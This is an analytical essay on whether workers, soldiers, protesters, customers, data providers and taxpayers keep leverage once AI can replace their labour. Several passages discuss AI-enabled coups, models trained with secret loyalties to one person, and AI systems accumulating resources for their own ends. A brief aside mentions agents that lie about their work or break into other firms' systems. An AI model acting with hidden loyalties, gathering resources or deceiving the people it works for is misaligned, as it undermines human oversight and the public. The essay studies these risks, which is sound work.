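By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI agents have also started to do research. In one experiment, Anthropic had them work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. The agents closed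 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic thinks the clearest advantage people keep in research is in choosing what to work on. Its staff looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, then asked models what to do next. The best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The test shows quick progress, but it does not show that the model has better judgement overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement.

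The most detailed outside investigation is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

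In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli separately counts the effect of extra computing power for experiments, which a company has good reason to buy when its researchers become faster.

Researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on things other than their labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that research labour would have had to speed up by four to nine times to double overall progress. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, since researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

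Anthropic researchers' leverage over the company depends on what its AI could do without them. If AI makes a researcher ten times as productive but cannot work alone, the company loses ten times as much when that researcher leaves. The productivity gain therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic needs its researchers only a tenth as much.

A model that Tadepalli borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes this easier to see. The pace of software progress is proportional to

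labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. Suppose every researcher walks out and the company keeps its compute. If AI alone can do 10% of the labour that people and AI were doing together, progress slows by 72%. If it can do half, progress slows by 32%, and if it can do 90%, by only 6%.

However, a reckless leader does not have to replace everyone. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff and only 50 are willing to help with a plan. The plan cannot go ahead if it takes 300 people, but it can if AI has cut that number to 40, even though the company still could not run without people. Anthropic describes one future in which people continue to set the direction of research and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Its leader could choose 100 people who are willing to go along.

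The argument from staff refusal therefore fails at premise 3, even before AI can do every job in the company. It still works today against a plan that needs most of a lab's staff, since leading models fall short of the standard that Epoch AI applies to its own employees. That could change soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Extrapolating from a short trend is risky, but well before research is fully automated, a plan could need fewer people than are willing to help.

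### Soldiers and officials who would refuse unlawful orders

The political scientist Gene Sharp developed the best-known theory of why rulers depend on the people they rule. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that all of a ruler's power comes from other people's belief in the ruler's authority, from their labour, skills and habits of obedience, and from the property and punishments the ruler can command. All of these depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires people to make arrests and guard prisons. If enough people refuse to cooperate, the ruler can no longer force them.

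People who expect soldiers and officials to stop an unlawful seizure of power are applying Sharp's theory to a particular case:

1. Seizing and holding power takes many people.
2. Enough of them would see that their orders were unlawful, and would refuse or stall.
3. The leader could not manage without them or replace them in time.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to overturn the declaration. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not pass the order on. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to the assembly. Another officer delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes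 because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. By about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber, some by climbing the fence, and they voted unanimously to end martial law, which Yoon did a few hours later.

Few of these officers openly defied the president, and many soldiers and police officers obeyed, some breaking windows to get into the building. Kwak also faced prosecution and had reason to stress his reluctance. But the troops never cleared the chamber, and a few well-placed people working slowly were enough to give the lawmakers time to vote. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

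One weakness in Sharp's theory is that a ruler needs somebody's cooperation, but not necessarily that of the people resisting. The peace researcher Johan Galtung made this point in 1989 about Israelis and Palestinians. Non-cooperation does little to a ruler who does not need the people resisting, or who would prefer them to leave. An occupying power, for example, can bring in its own soldiers and workers. The resisters then have to influence the ruler through others whose support the ruler does need. AI could let a ruler do without almost anyone's cooperation.

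Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the premise that even dictators depend on other people, and they argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one person. A head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company would then have fewer people to win over before trying to seize power. After a coup, AI could do the work of anyone who went on strike, and could even replace the leader's original supporters, who would lose their leverage over the leader.

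The danger they describe requires AI far more capable than today's. It would also have to be used by armed forces, which for now depend on people. *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values*, a 2026 newsletter, notes that fully autonomous AI weapons were not in use, although AI was already automating or assisting significant parts of military operations.

Because much of a soldier's work is physical, soldiers should remain necessary for longer than intelligence analysts or clerks. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but the savings only matter once robots can do the work. A leader may not have to wait until robots can replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units could not intervene. Soldiers' refusal stops being a reliable check once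 machines and a loyal minority are enough, as with the company's 50 willing engineers.

AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal requests, especially when governments use them. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request. An AI system could be more dependable than an officer in some ways, because it has no career or family to threaten, and if one copy refuses, every other copy probably will too.

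But whoever controls a model's training can train it not to refuse. A leader who wants 100 officers to obey has to win over or replace each of them, while a single change to a model can alter every machine that runs it. This is already a concern with Google's Pentagon contract. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove safeguards in its models if they prevent the government from doing something lawful. Anthropic refused the "any lawful purpose" terms, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Refusing to help with lawful surveillance is different from refusing to help with a coup, but in both cases the customer can look for a supplier that is more willing to help.

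A less obvious problem arises if nobody decides whom the machines should obey. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance about which comes first. In some situations, such robots would carry out illegal orders. Forethought's proposed remedies include auditing models for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. These seem sensible, but an institution with the power to require them must do so before the machines are deployed.

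The argument from soldiers' refusal fails on its own terms at premise 3. Building refusal into AI models could support the same conclusion, but the conclusion would then depend on who can change the models rather than on whether the leader needs people. Desk officials would be the first to lose their ability to obstruct. Soldiers and police would keep theirs until machines could do so much of the guarding of buildings and detaining of people that a loyal minority could do the rest.

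### Strikes and protests that restrain governments

When insiders obey, the public can still try to stop a government from outside. The argument that it will succeed goes as follows:

1. A large part of the population can stop work or take to the streets together.
2. This would cost the government more than giving way.
3. The government cannot break the movement up or wait for it to end.

The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of the campaigns aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is mainly because nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society. Some of those people have relatives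 in the police or the army, which makes it harder for the government to count on its forces.

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part. Chenoweth looked again in 2020 and reported two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. Both rulers had oil income and help from foreign troops. Two cases cannot prove much, but they fit Galtung's point, since these rulers needed their own people's work and obedience less than most rulers do.

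The comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns may also overstate the effect of nonviolence, because organisers may choose it where a government is already fragile. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, and suggested that recent movements were smaller and relied too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig found that movements dominated by industrial workers were especially likely to bring about democracy. Both findings suggest that strikes help movements succeed in ways that demonstrations do not, though industrial workers also tend to be better organised than other protesters.

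Under intelligence abundance, strikes would lose most of their power, because a government could wait them out if machines can keep electricity, food and transport going. Premise 3 also assumes that soldiers and police might refuse to clear the streets, so mass protest becomes riskier if the government can do that without them.

Governments have needed ordinary people as soldiers as well as workers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxation in 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most when they mobilised mass armies. The top rate of US income tax rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that this happened mainly because people thought it fair for the rich to pay more when the state conscripted poor men to fight and the rich made money from the war.

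This explanation does not depend on anyone threatening to withhold anything, but it still fails if robots replace soldiers, because a population that sends robots to war makes no sacrifice for the rich to match.

Mass armies may also have helped to spread the vote. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and in 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30. But military service was neither enough to win the vote nor essential to it. Prussia conscripted men for a century while keeping a voting system that heavily favoured the rich, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Some historians and economists put more weight on the fear of revolution as a cause.

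The end of the mass army partly tests what happens when the state stops needing people for a particular role. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways made huge armies possible and that accurate long-range weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Americans kept the vote, but the top rate of income tax fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Tax rates fell for many reasons, and the government still needed Americans as workers and taxpayers, so the case differs greatly from intelligence abundance. Still, it suggests that a right can outlast the need that helped to create it, and that a favourable policy may be easier to reverse.

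Protest also works by changing minds, which does not require anyone to be economically necessary. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared American districts where it rained on the day of the first big Tea Party rallies in 2009 with similar districts where it stayed dry. The dry districts had larger crowds, and Republicans won more votes there in the following year's elections. A protest of this kind does almost no immediate harm to the government. It matters because politicians can lose their jobs, so it works only as long as elections can remove them.

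The argument from mass protest therefore weakens, and whether it still holds depends on premise 2. Strikes lose their force, but protests that persuade voters still matter wherever a government has to win elections. Strikes would lose their force later than they do for AI researchers, because essential services need people to repair cables, drive lorries and unload ships. This would also happen unevenly. A strike by office workers might achieve little while electricians could still shut down a city, so the office workers would have to persuade the electricians to strike on their behalf.

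## Customers who can stop buying

Customers, like workers, can put pressure on an AI company, because they can take their money elsewhere. Two hopeful arguments about AI depend on this. One is that developers will have to make AI safe because buyers reject dangerous products. The other is that the owners of AI cannot let the public grow poor, because somebody has to buy what the machines make.

### Whether buyers will pay for safety

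Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the first argument at a WIRED event in December 2025. She said no customer asks for a less safe product, and compared Anthropic's openness about its models' faults to a car maker releasing crash-test results. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, talks of a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a safety practice and its rivals copy it to avoid looking worse.

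Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that promised stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so it is hard to say how much customers influenced these decisions.

The claim that buyers will make AI safe needs four premises:

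1. Buyers can tell a safer AI product from a more dangerous one.
2. They care enough about the danger to pay more or to switch.
3. Somebody offers a safer product that does the job.
4. The developer needs their money enough to change.

Premise 2 holds for some dangers but not others. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its clients' records or invent figures, because the bank would bear the loss. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a virus. The bank would never ask for such help, and if the stranger got it, most of the harm would fall on other people.

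Suppose a safeguard would add $10 million a year to what a developer's customers pay. It would save those customers $2 million a year in expected losses and everyone else $500 million. The safeguard is well worth having, but customers who think only of their own losses would pay at most $2 million for it, so the developer has no commercial reason to add it.

Cars have the same problem. For decades the US government's five-star crash ratings measured only how well a car protected the people inside it. Car makers competed for good ratings, while pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Taller and heavier vehicles probably explain only part of the rise, but a buyer might sensibly choose one to protect their own family.

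Reliability for the buyer overlaps with safety for everyone else. No company wants an AI agent that lies about its work or breaks into another firm's computers to finish a task, so buyers reward some of the research that makes AI less likely to pursue aims of its own. Buyers have less reason to reward safeguards that restrict what they can do themselves. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which a large customer used its buying power to demand fewer safeguards.

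Customers also have no say over a model that a company keeps for its own use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it will lose to rivals if this fails, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. If a model is most dangerous while it is helping to build its successor, the danger arises before customers can refuse to buy it.

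The argument holds as a claim about reliability, because companies and governments that buy AI would want it to work for them even if they employed nobody. But it fails at premise 2 as a claim about everyone else's safety, even today, when AI companies still need all the customers they can get.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Customers sometimes act on moral grounds, which could make up for what self-interest leaves out. The best recent test began in early 2026, when a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. According to Financial News (2026), the organisers promised to continue until OpenAI's leaders pledged to stop funding Donald Trump, the Republican Party and the technology industry's political action committees.

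In an appeal quoted in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting ChatGPT*, the historian Rutger Bregman argued that a boycott might work because switching to a rival takes ten seconds, OpenAI was losing money, and its investors were watching subscriber numbers closely. Then, on 28 February, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, just after Anthropic had refused one.

That day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. Lee (2026) reports this figure in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, using estimates from the app data firm Sensor Tower. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart, up from 124th a month earlier, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

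The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Daily US users fell 2% from the week before, and daily users worldwide rose 3% on the Monday after the announcement. Uninstalls can quadruple with little effect on the number of users if few people uninstall an app on a normal day. Visits to the US website fell further, by 17% on the Sunday, though some of that may have been the usual weekend lull. Lee's figures also cannot separate the effect of QuitGPT from that of the Pentagon news, which would have upset some users without any campaign.

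QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, while over 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the claim covers people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 1.5% of the $40 billion annual rate its revenue had reached by August.

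Of about 41,000 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later, according to YipitData, which tracks subscriptions through emailed receipts. Without a comparable figure for a period with no boycott, nobody can say how many of the others left in protest. People who had been paying for both services were about five times as likely to keep only Claude as to keep only ChatGPT, but they may have just preferred Claude.

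The protest had some effect. Within days Sam Altman said that OpenAI would add wording against domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract, though OpenAI's critics in the industry had also been asking for this. OpenAI kept the contract. By the third quarter its revenue was growing quickly again, rising nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

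Free ChatGPT users have even less to withhold. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT* wondered whether their leaving would help OpenAI by saving it computing costs. Advertising has since given OpenAI some revenue from free users, but by August it was bringing in only a little under $1 billion a year, or roughly a dollar per weekly user.

### The customers AI companies listen to

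OpenAI depends less and less on individual subscribers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. At the start of the year, consumers brought in 60% of revenue and businesses 40%, and the company had not expected the shares to be equal until the end of December.

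Anthropic already relied more on business customers than OpenAI did. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. If those firms left, Anthropic would lose at least $1 billion a year, more than OpenAI would have lost if every QuitGPT supporter had cancelled a subscription. The firms would also find it easier to coordinate than QuitGPT's 2.5 million supporters.

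Business customers use this leverage mostly to get lower prices. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and the head of another company calls the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential". OpenAI has responded to similar pressure by cutting prices and making its models more efficient. Developers clearly change course when big customers insist, but the argument about safety is weak because it needs those customers to insist on safety as well as lower prices.

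Households have more influence over AI companies than their own subscriptions give them, because many of the companies' business customers earn their money from households. An insurer that uses Claude to process claims will buy less of it if fewer people can afford insurance. But to use this influence deliberately, people would have to give up their insurance as well as their chatbot, and very few would.

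Consumer boycotts would weaken further if AI replaced most paid work, because people would have little money to withhold. Boycotts could still embarrass a company in front of voters or regulators, but that influence depends on politics rather than on the company needing customers' money.

### Who would buy the output

Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union, liked to tell a story about visiting an automated Ford factory in the 1950s. A manager asked how he would collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how the company would get the machines to buy Fords.

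His reply is the best-known form of the argument that owners cannot afford to let everyone else become poor. Written out, it runs:

1. Owners want to sell what their machines produce.
2. Most of the output has to go to ordinary households.
3. Households can buy it only if they receive wages or some other income.
4. So the owners will make sure that households keep an income.

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth does not follow for any single company. A supermarket chain that spends an extra $1 million on wages might get $50,000 back in sales to its own staff, and only a fraction of that is profit. Each company benefits more when other employers pay its customers well. To keep customers' incomes up, owners would have to act together or support a government that taxed them all.

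Premise 2 has the more serious problem. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, but no law of economics requires this, since output can also go to investment or to the government. Households in China consume only about 40% of what the country produces, and investment takes about as much.

The table compares a rounded version of today's economy with a possible automated one. Both leave out foreign trade. The units measure quantities of goods and services, so the automated economy produces three times as much.

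| Who uses the output | Today | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Wage earners, later former workers | 55 | 5 |
| Owners' consumption | 15 | 45 |
| Government | 15 | 50 |
| Investment | 15 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

In the automated economy nobody earns a wage, so all 300 of income before tax goes to owners. The government taxes them 55, spends 50 and gives 5 to former workers. Owners consume 45 of the remaining 245 and invest 200, mostly by buying machines, buildings and power stations from one another. Everything the economy produces has a buyer, yet former workers consume 91% less than before.

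Investing 200 can make sense even if hardly anyone will ever consume what it produces. A robot factory can sell robots to a mine, which sells metal to the robot factory, and both can keep growing for as long as their owners want more robots and metal. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine suggest that a government may want territory, a rich person may want to colonise Mars, and all such owners will want to protect their position, which could take any amount of resources. They think much of the economy could eventually run in loops that bypass human consumers.

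Korinek and Lockwood divide the same change into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people remain the main consumers because the owners of capital spend their returns on themselves. Governments can still raise money by taxing that spending. In the second, AI uses a growing share of output. This could happen because a few owners already have nearly everything they want to consume and reinvest the rest, or because AI systems accumulate resources for their own purposes.

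In their model of the second stage, one AI entity owns all the capital. It uses a fixed share of output for its own purposes, pays a tax on what is left and reinvests the remainder. People consume only what the tax brings in. If the capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed, an annual tax of 4% would slow that growth to about 15% and give people an income worth nearly 5% of the capital stock. With no tax, people would consume nothing and the economy would grow at its fastest.

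Korinek and Lockwood's model shows that an economy can grow quickly without human customers if whoever controls the capital wants something other than sales to the public. They built the model to find the best tax rate for people, and it does not predict that a government would decline to tax the AI.

People could also lose their importance as customers without becoming poor. If output rose to 10,000 and former workers consumed 60, they would live slightly better than wage earners do today but buy only 0.6% of what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when people cannot meet even their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making the goods people need. The owners' need for customers does not prevent either outcome.

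Reuther's argument therefore fails at premise 2. It would still hold for companies that can sell only to ordinary households, such as café chains and supermarkets. These companies might campaign for generous public incomes, but they would lose wealth and political influence along with their customers.

### A slump on the way there

The accounts of the automated economy balance because investment has grown enormously. If wages fell before investment grew that much, there could be a slump. Suppose that, starting from today's economy, wage earners' consumption drops from 55 to 40 while investment rises only from 15 to 20. Total spending falls from 100 to 90. A tenth of what companies used to make goes unsold, so they cut production and lay off more workers, and spending falls again.

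AI companies would suffer too, because they have committed to heavy spending before they know what they will earn. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic had signed infrastructure deals worth $630 billion by October 2026. It could not cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. If its business customers cut back because households had stopped spending, Anthropic would still owe the $441 billion.

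During a slump like this, owners would have a selfish reason to support payments to the public. There is some precedent from March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy and the US Senate voted 96–0 for a package that included $1,200 for most adults. Its supporters wanted to relieve hardship as well as keep spending up, and they expected people to go back to work, so the vote is only weak evidence of what a government would do for workers it no longer needed.

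A government can also end a slump without giving money to households. US unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to below 2% by 1943, mainly because the government was buying so many ships, aircraft and weapons. Those purchases restored household incomes because factories needed workers. If robots did the work, a government could buy weapons or data centres until the machines were in full use again, and most households would still have no wages.

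A slump could therefore give the public some leverage for a while. People would gain much more by using it to secure a lasting claim on the income from AI, such as shares they own outright, than by accepting a payment that ends with the slump, because AI's owners might never again have a commercial reason to grant such a claim.

### Data as something to withhold

Users supply technology companies with data as well as money. Vincent, Li and colleagues, in *Data Leverage* (2021), describe how people could use their data to change what a company does. They could delete it or stop producing it (a "data strike"), poison it with misleading information, or give it to a competitor. In an earlier simulation of film recommendations, Vincent, Hecht and Sen found that a data strike could make a company's recommendations worse even if the strikers went on using the service.

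The argument that data will give the public leverage over AI companies assumes that the companies will keep wanting new data from people and that people can refuse to provide it. Refusing effectively is hard because one person's data makes almost no difference to a large model. A data strike therefore needs huge numbers of people, and it cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. The right to refuse may also belong to someone else. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to posts that Reddit's users had written for free.

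Synthetic data, which computers generate, reduces the need for new human data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, then won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had defeated one of the world's best players. Language models can learn mathematics and programming in a similar way, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. A data strike by mathematicians would therefore do little to slow such training.

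Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models got worse and lost information about rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this decline largely disappears if developers keep the original human data and add the synthetic data to it. AI companies already have the original data, and a strike that began now would not take it away, so the decline doesn't guarantee that they will always need people to write.

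People keep a stronger bargaining position where the information is new, because computing alone cannot reveal who won yesterday's election or whether a patient's pain has gone. News publishers can therefore charge for access to their reporting, and patients could refuse to share their records. Sensors and AI interviewers could gather some of this information without journalists or doctors, but they would still need some people to cooperate.

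Data leverage therefore weakens under the replacement test. It fails for skills that machines can practise and check by themselves, and it lasts longest for facts about people's lives and wishes. Even those facts give people leverage only if a company has a use for them. Advertisers pay to know what people want because people have money to spend, and would pay much less if those people could no longer buy anything.

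## Governments that need taxpayers

Households help pay for governments through taxes, and according to a long-standing theory, this is how many people first gained a say in politics. A ruler needs money from people who could refuse to pay, hide it or take it elsewhere, so the ruler offers them something in return, such as a parliament that can veto taxes. If AI companies came to pay most of a government's taxes, the public could lose this leverage even if the government had more money than ever.

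England is the usual example. In the seventeenth century its kings repeatedly raised money without Parliament's consent, through forced loans, new customs charges and the sale of monopolies. Resentment of this helped cause a civil war in 1642 and the overthrow of James II in 1688. Parliament then offered the crown to William and Mary on terms that strengthened its control over taxation. Investors trusted a government that Parliament could hold to its promises, and their loans raised its debt from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

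### Why rulers bargain with taxpayers

Bates and Lien argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (1985) that a government seeking revenue may follow taxpayers' wishes on policy to make them more willing to pay. Taxpayers can get better terms if they can easily move their assets.

Suppose a king taxes the property of merchants and landowners at 10% a year, and each group owns £1,000 worth. Both groups oppose a war he wants to fight. If he declares it, the merchants will ship half their goods to a foreign port, and he will lose £50 a year. The landowners can't move their fields, so he will lose nothing from them. He may give up the war to keep the merchants' money, but he has no financial reason to give it up for the landowners, even though they pay just as much tax.

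Bates and Lien meant their model to explain both the origins and the limits of democracy, since it shows how particular groups of owners can gain control over policy. England fits this account. In 1780, almost a century after Parliament's victory, fewer than 3% of people in England and Wales could vote.

People who cannot leave may still be able to evade taxes. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Margaret Levi argued that collecting every tax by force would cost too much, so governments rely on "quasi-voluntary compliance". People choose to pay, but they know the government will punish them if it catches them evading. They pay more willingly if the government keeps its promises and they believe others are paying too. A government that loses their trust has to spend more on inspectors and still collects less.

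Modern wage earners can do little to resist in this way, because employers usually deduct the tax before paying them. The US tax authority estimates that people fail to report about 1% of their wages, but 55% of income that nobody else reports to it. A business owner can therefore leave tax unpaid much more easily than an employee can.

Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) explains why only some rulers bargained for the money they needed. War became steadily more expensive, and a ruler who could not pay for it risked losing territory. Merchants in the trading cities of Italy could hide or move their wealth, and they took a large share in government. Russia had few such merchants, so its rulers gave landlords power over the peasants in exchange for revenue and service. Russia's rulers depended on peasants for revenue at least as much as Venice depended on its merchants,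 but the peasants could not easily leave, and soldiers could force them to pay. Like enslaved workers in the American South, they were economically necessary but had very little leverage.

### How AI capital could gain the leverage that workers lose

Oil states and tax experiments provide more recent tests of the theory. If Bates and Lien are right, governments would defer to the owners of AI more than they now defer to workers, even if both groups paid the same amount of tax, because AI is easier to move. A worker who emigrates needs a visa and leaves friends and family behind. The owner of a trained AI model can copy it to another country within hours, and can often book the profits in a third.

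Some AI capital is harder to move. Once a company has built a data centre, it can ship the chips elsewhere, but not the building or its connection to the power grid. The company has the most leverage before it builds, while several places are competing for the investment. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other US state, gave up $928 million in sales tax on data centre equipment in the 2023 financial year. Profits are easier to move. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made abroad to tax havens.

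When owners of mobile wealth win concessions, other people sometimes benefit. A merchant who fears arbitrary seizure wants independent courts, which poorer people may also be able to use. In *Democratic spillovers*, Silve even says that democracy came only where representative bodies stood for the owners of the more mobile asset. But Silve contrasts this with Latin America, where concentrated wealth led to legal reforms that favoured established companies and multinationals, while autocrats grew stronger through their ties to big property owners. In a related paper, Silve cites scholars who think that open capital markets can help elites tighten their grip on power. An elite that can send its wealth abroad has less reason to want good policies at home.

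The owners of AI will probably want secure property and cheap electricity, as many other people do. Many owners will also want light regulation. A government considering a strict safety rule has to ask whether developers would leave, but most voters who support the rule cannot credibly threaten to move abroad and pay taxes there instead.

Governments can reduce this problem by acting together. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American ones from much of the scheme. Companies whose home government is powerful enough may not need to move to avoid the tax.

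### Who pays for governments now

Workers still pay for much of what governments do. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, taxes come to about a third of GDP. On average, roughly a quarter of this revenue comes from personal income tax and another quarter from social security contributions, which workers and employers pay on wages. Taxes on goods and services supply a little under a third, corporate income tax about an eighth, and property taxes about a twentieth.

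The United States relies more on personal income tax, which supplies over 40% of revenue across all levels of government. Social security contributions supply almost a quarter. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 financial year. About half came from personal income tax, a third from payroll taxes and 9% from corporate income tax. Some of the personal income tax was paid on dividends and capital gains rather than on earnings from work.

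Korinek and Lockwood prove that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most a government can raise by taxing labour approaches zero as a share of output. If wages made up 5% of output, a government that took all of them would collect only 5% of output. A consumption tax would keep raising revenue for longer, because in their model a constant 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20% tax on both wages and the capital people already own.

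However, paying a consumption tax would not give everyone leverage. Suppose a government pays an unemployed person $20,000 a year, and $4,000 of it returns as tax when the person spends it. The government still pays out $16,000 more than it receives. If the person stopped buying things in protest, the government could stop the payments and have more money than before the protest.

### What automation could do to European budgets

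Public finances could come under strain long before wages disappear. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the 27 European Union countries, which generally tax labour more heavily than capital and use taxes to fund services such as health care and education.

The model has a market sector and a public-service sector. In each, machines can do some tasks, people do the rest, and AI adds to the tasks machines can do. Bastani and colleagues fit the model to data from 2023, when wages made up 46% of the value produced in the market sector and 78% in public services. They put the average tax rate at 37% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. They then calculate how automation changes the deficit, meaning spending on public services minus revenue from taxes on labour, capital and consumption. They hold other parts of the budget constant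 as a share of the economy.

In the main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services, and each of these tasks initially costs 20% less. Output grows by 12%, wages by 2.8% and capital income by 23%. If public services expand as people want them to, the deficit grows by 0.87 percentage points of value added (the total value the economy produces).

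Most of the increase comes from the shift in income from labour to capital. For every €100 of value added, about €4.54 goes to capital instead of labour. The government would have taken 37% of that as tax and now takes 19.6%, so it collects about 79 cents less. Most of the rest of the increase arises because public services employ many people, whose wages have to keep up with market-sector wages.

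On these figures, revenue from the three taxes grows by between 10% and 11%, more slowly than output.

In this model, automating public services more quickly usually makes the deficit worse. Suppose machines take over another 5% of market tasks. The deficit grows by 0.83 points if public services automate nothing further, and by 0.92 points if they also automate another 5% of their tasks. The extra automation cuts spending by about 0.07 points, but it cuts tax revenue by about 0.17 points because more income goes to capital.

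Governments could avoid a larger deficit by providing less than people want. If they kept public services as they were, the deficit would shrink by 1.54 points. They could expand services by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, but demand would grow by 11.3%. The main result also depends on the assumption that pensions and other cash benefits keep pace with the economy. Raising them only as fast as wages would save about 1.5 points, more than enough to offset the increase in the deficit, but pensioners would fall behind the owners of capital.

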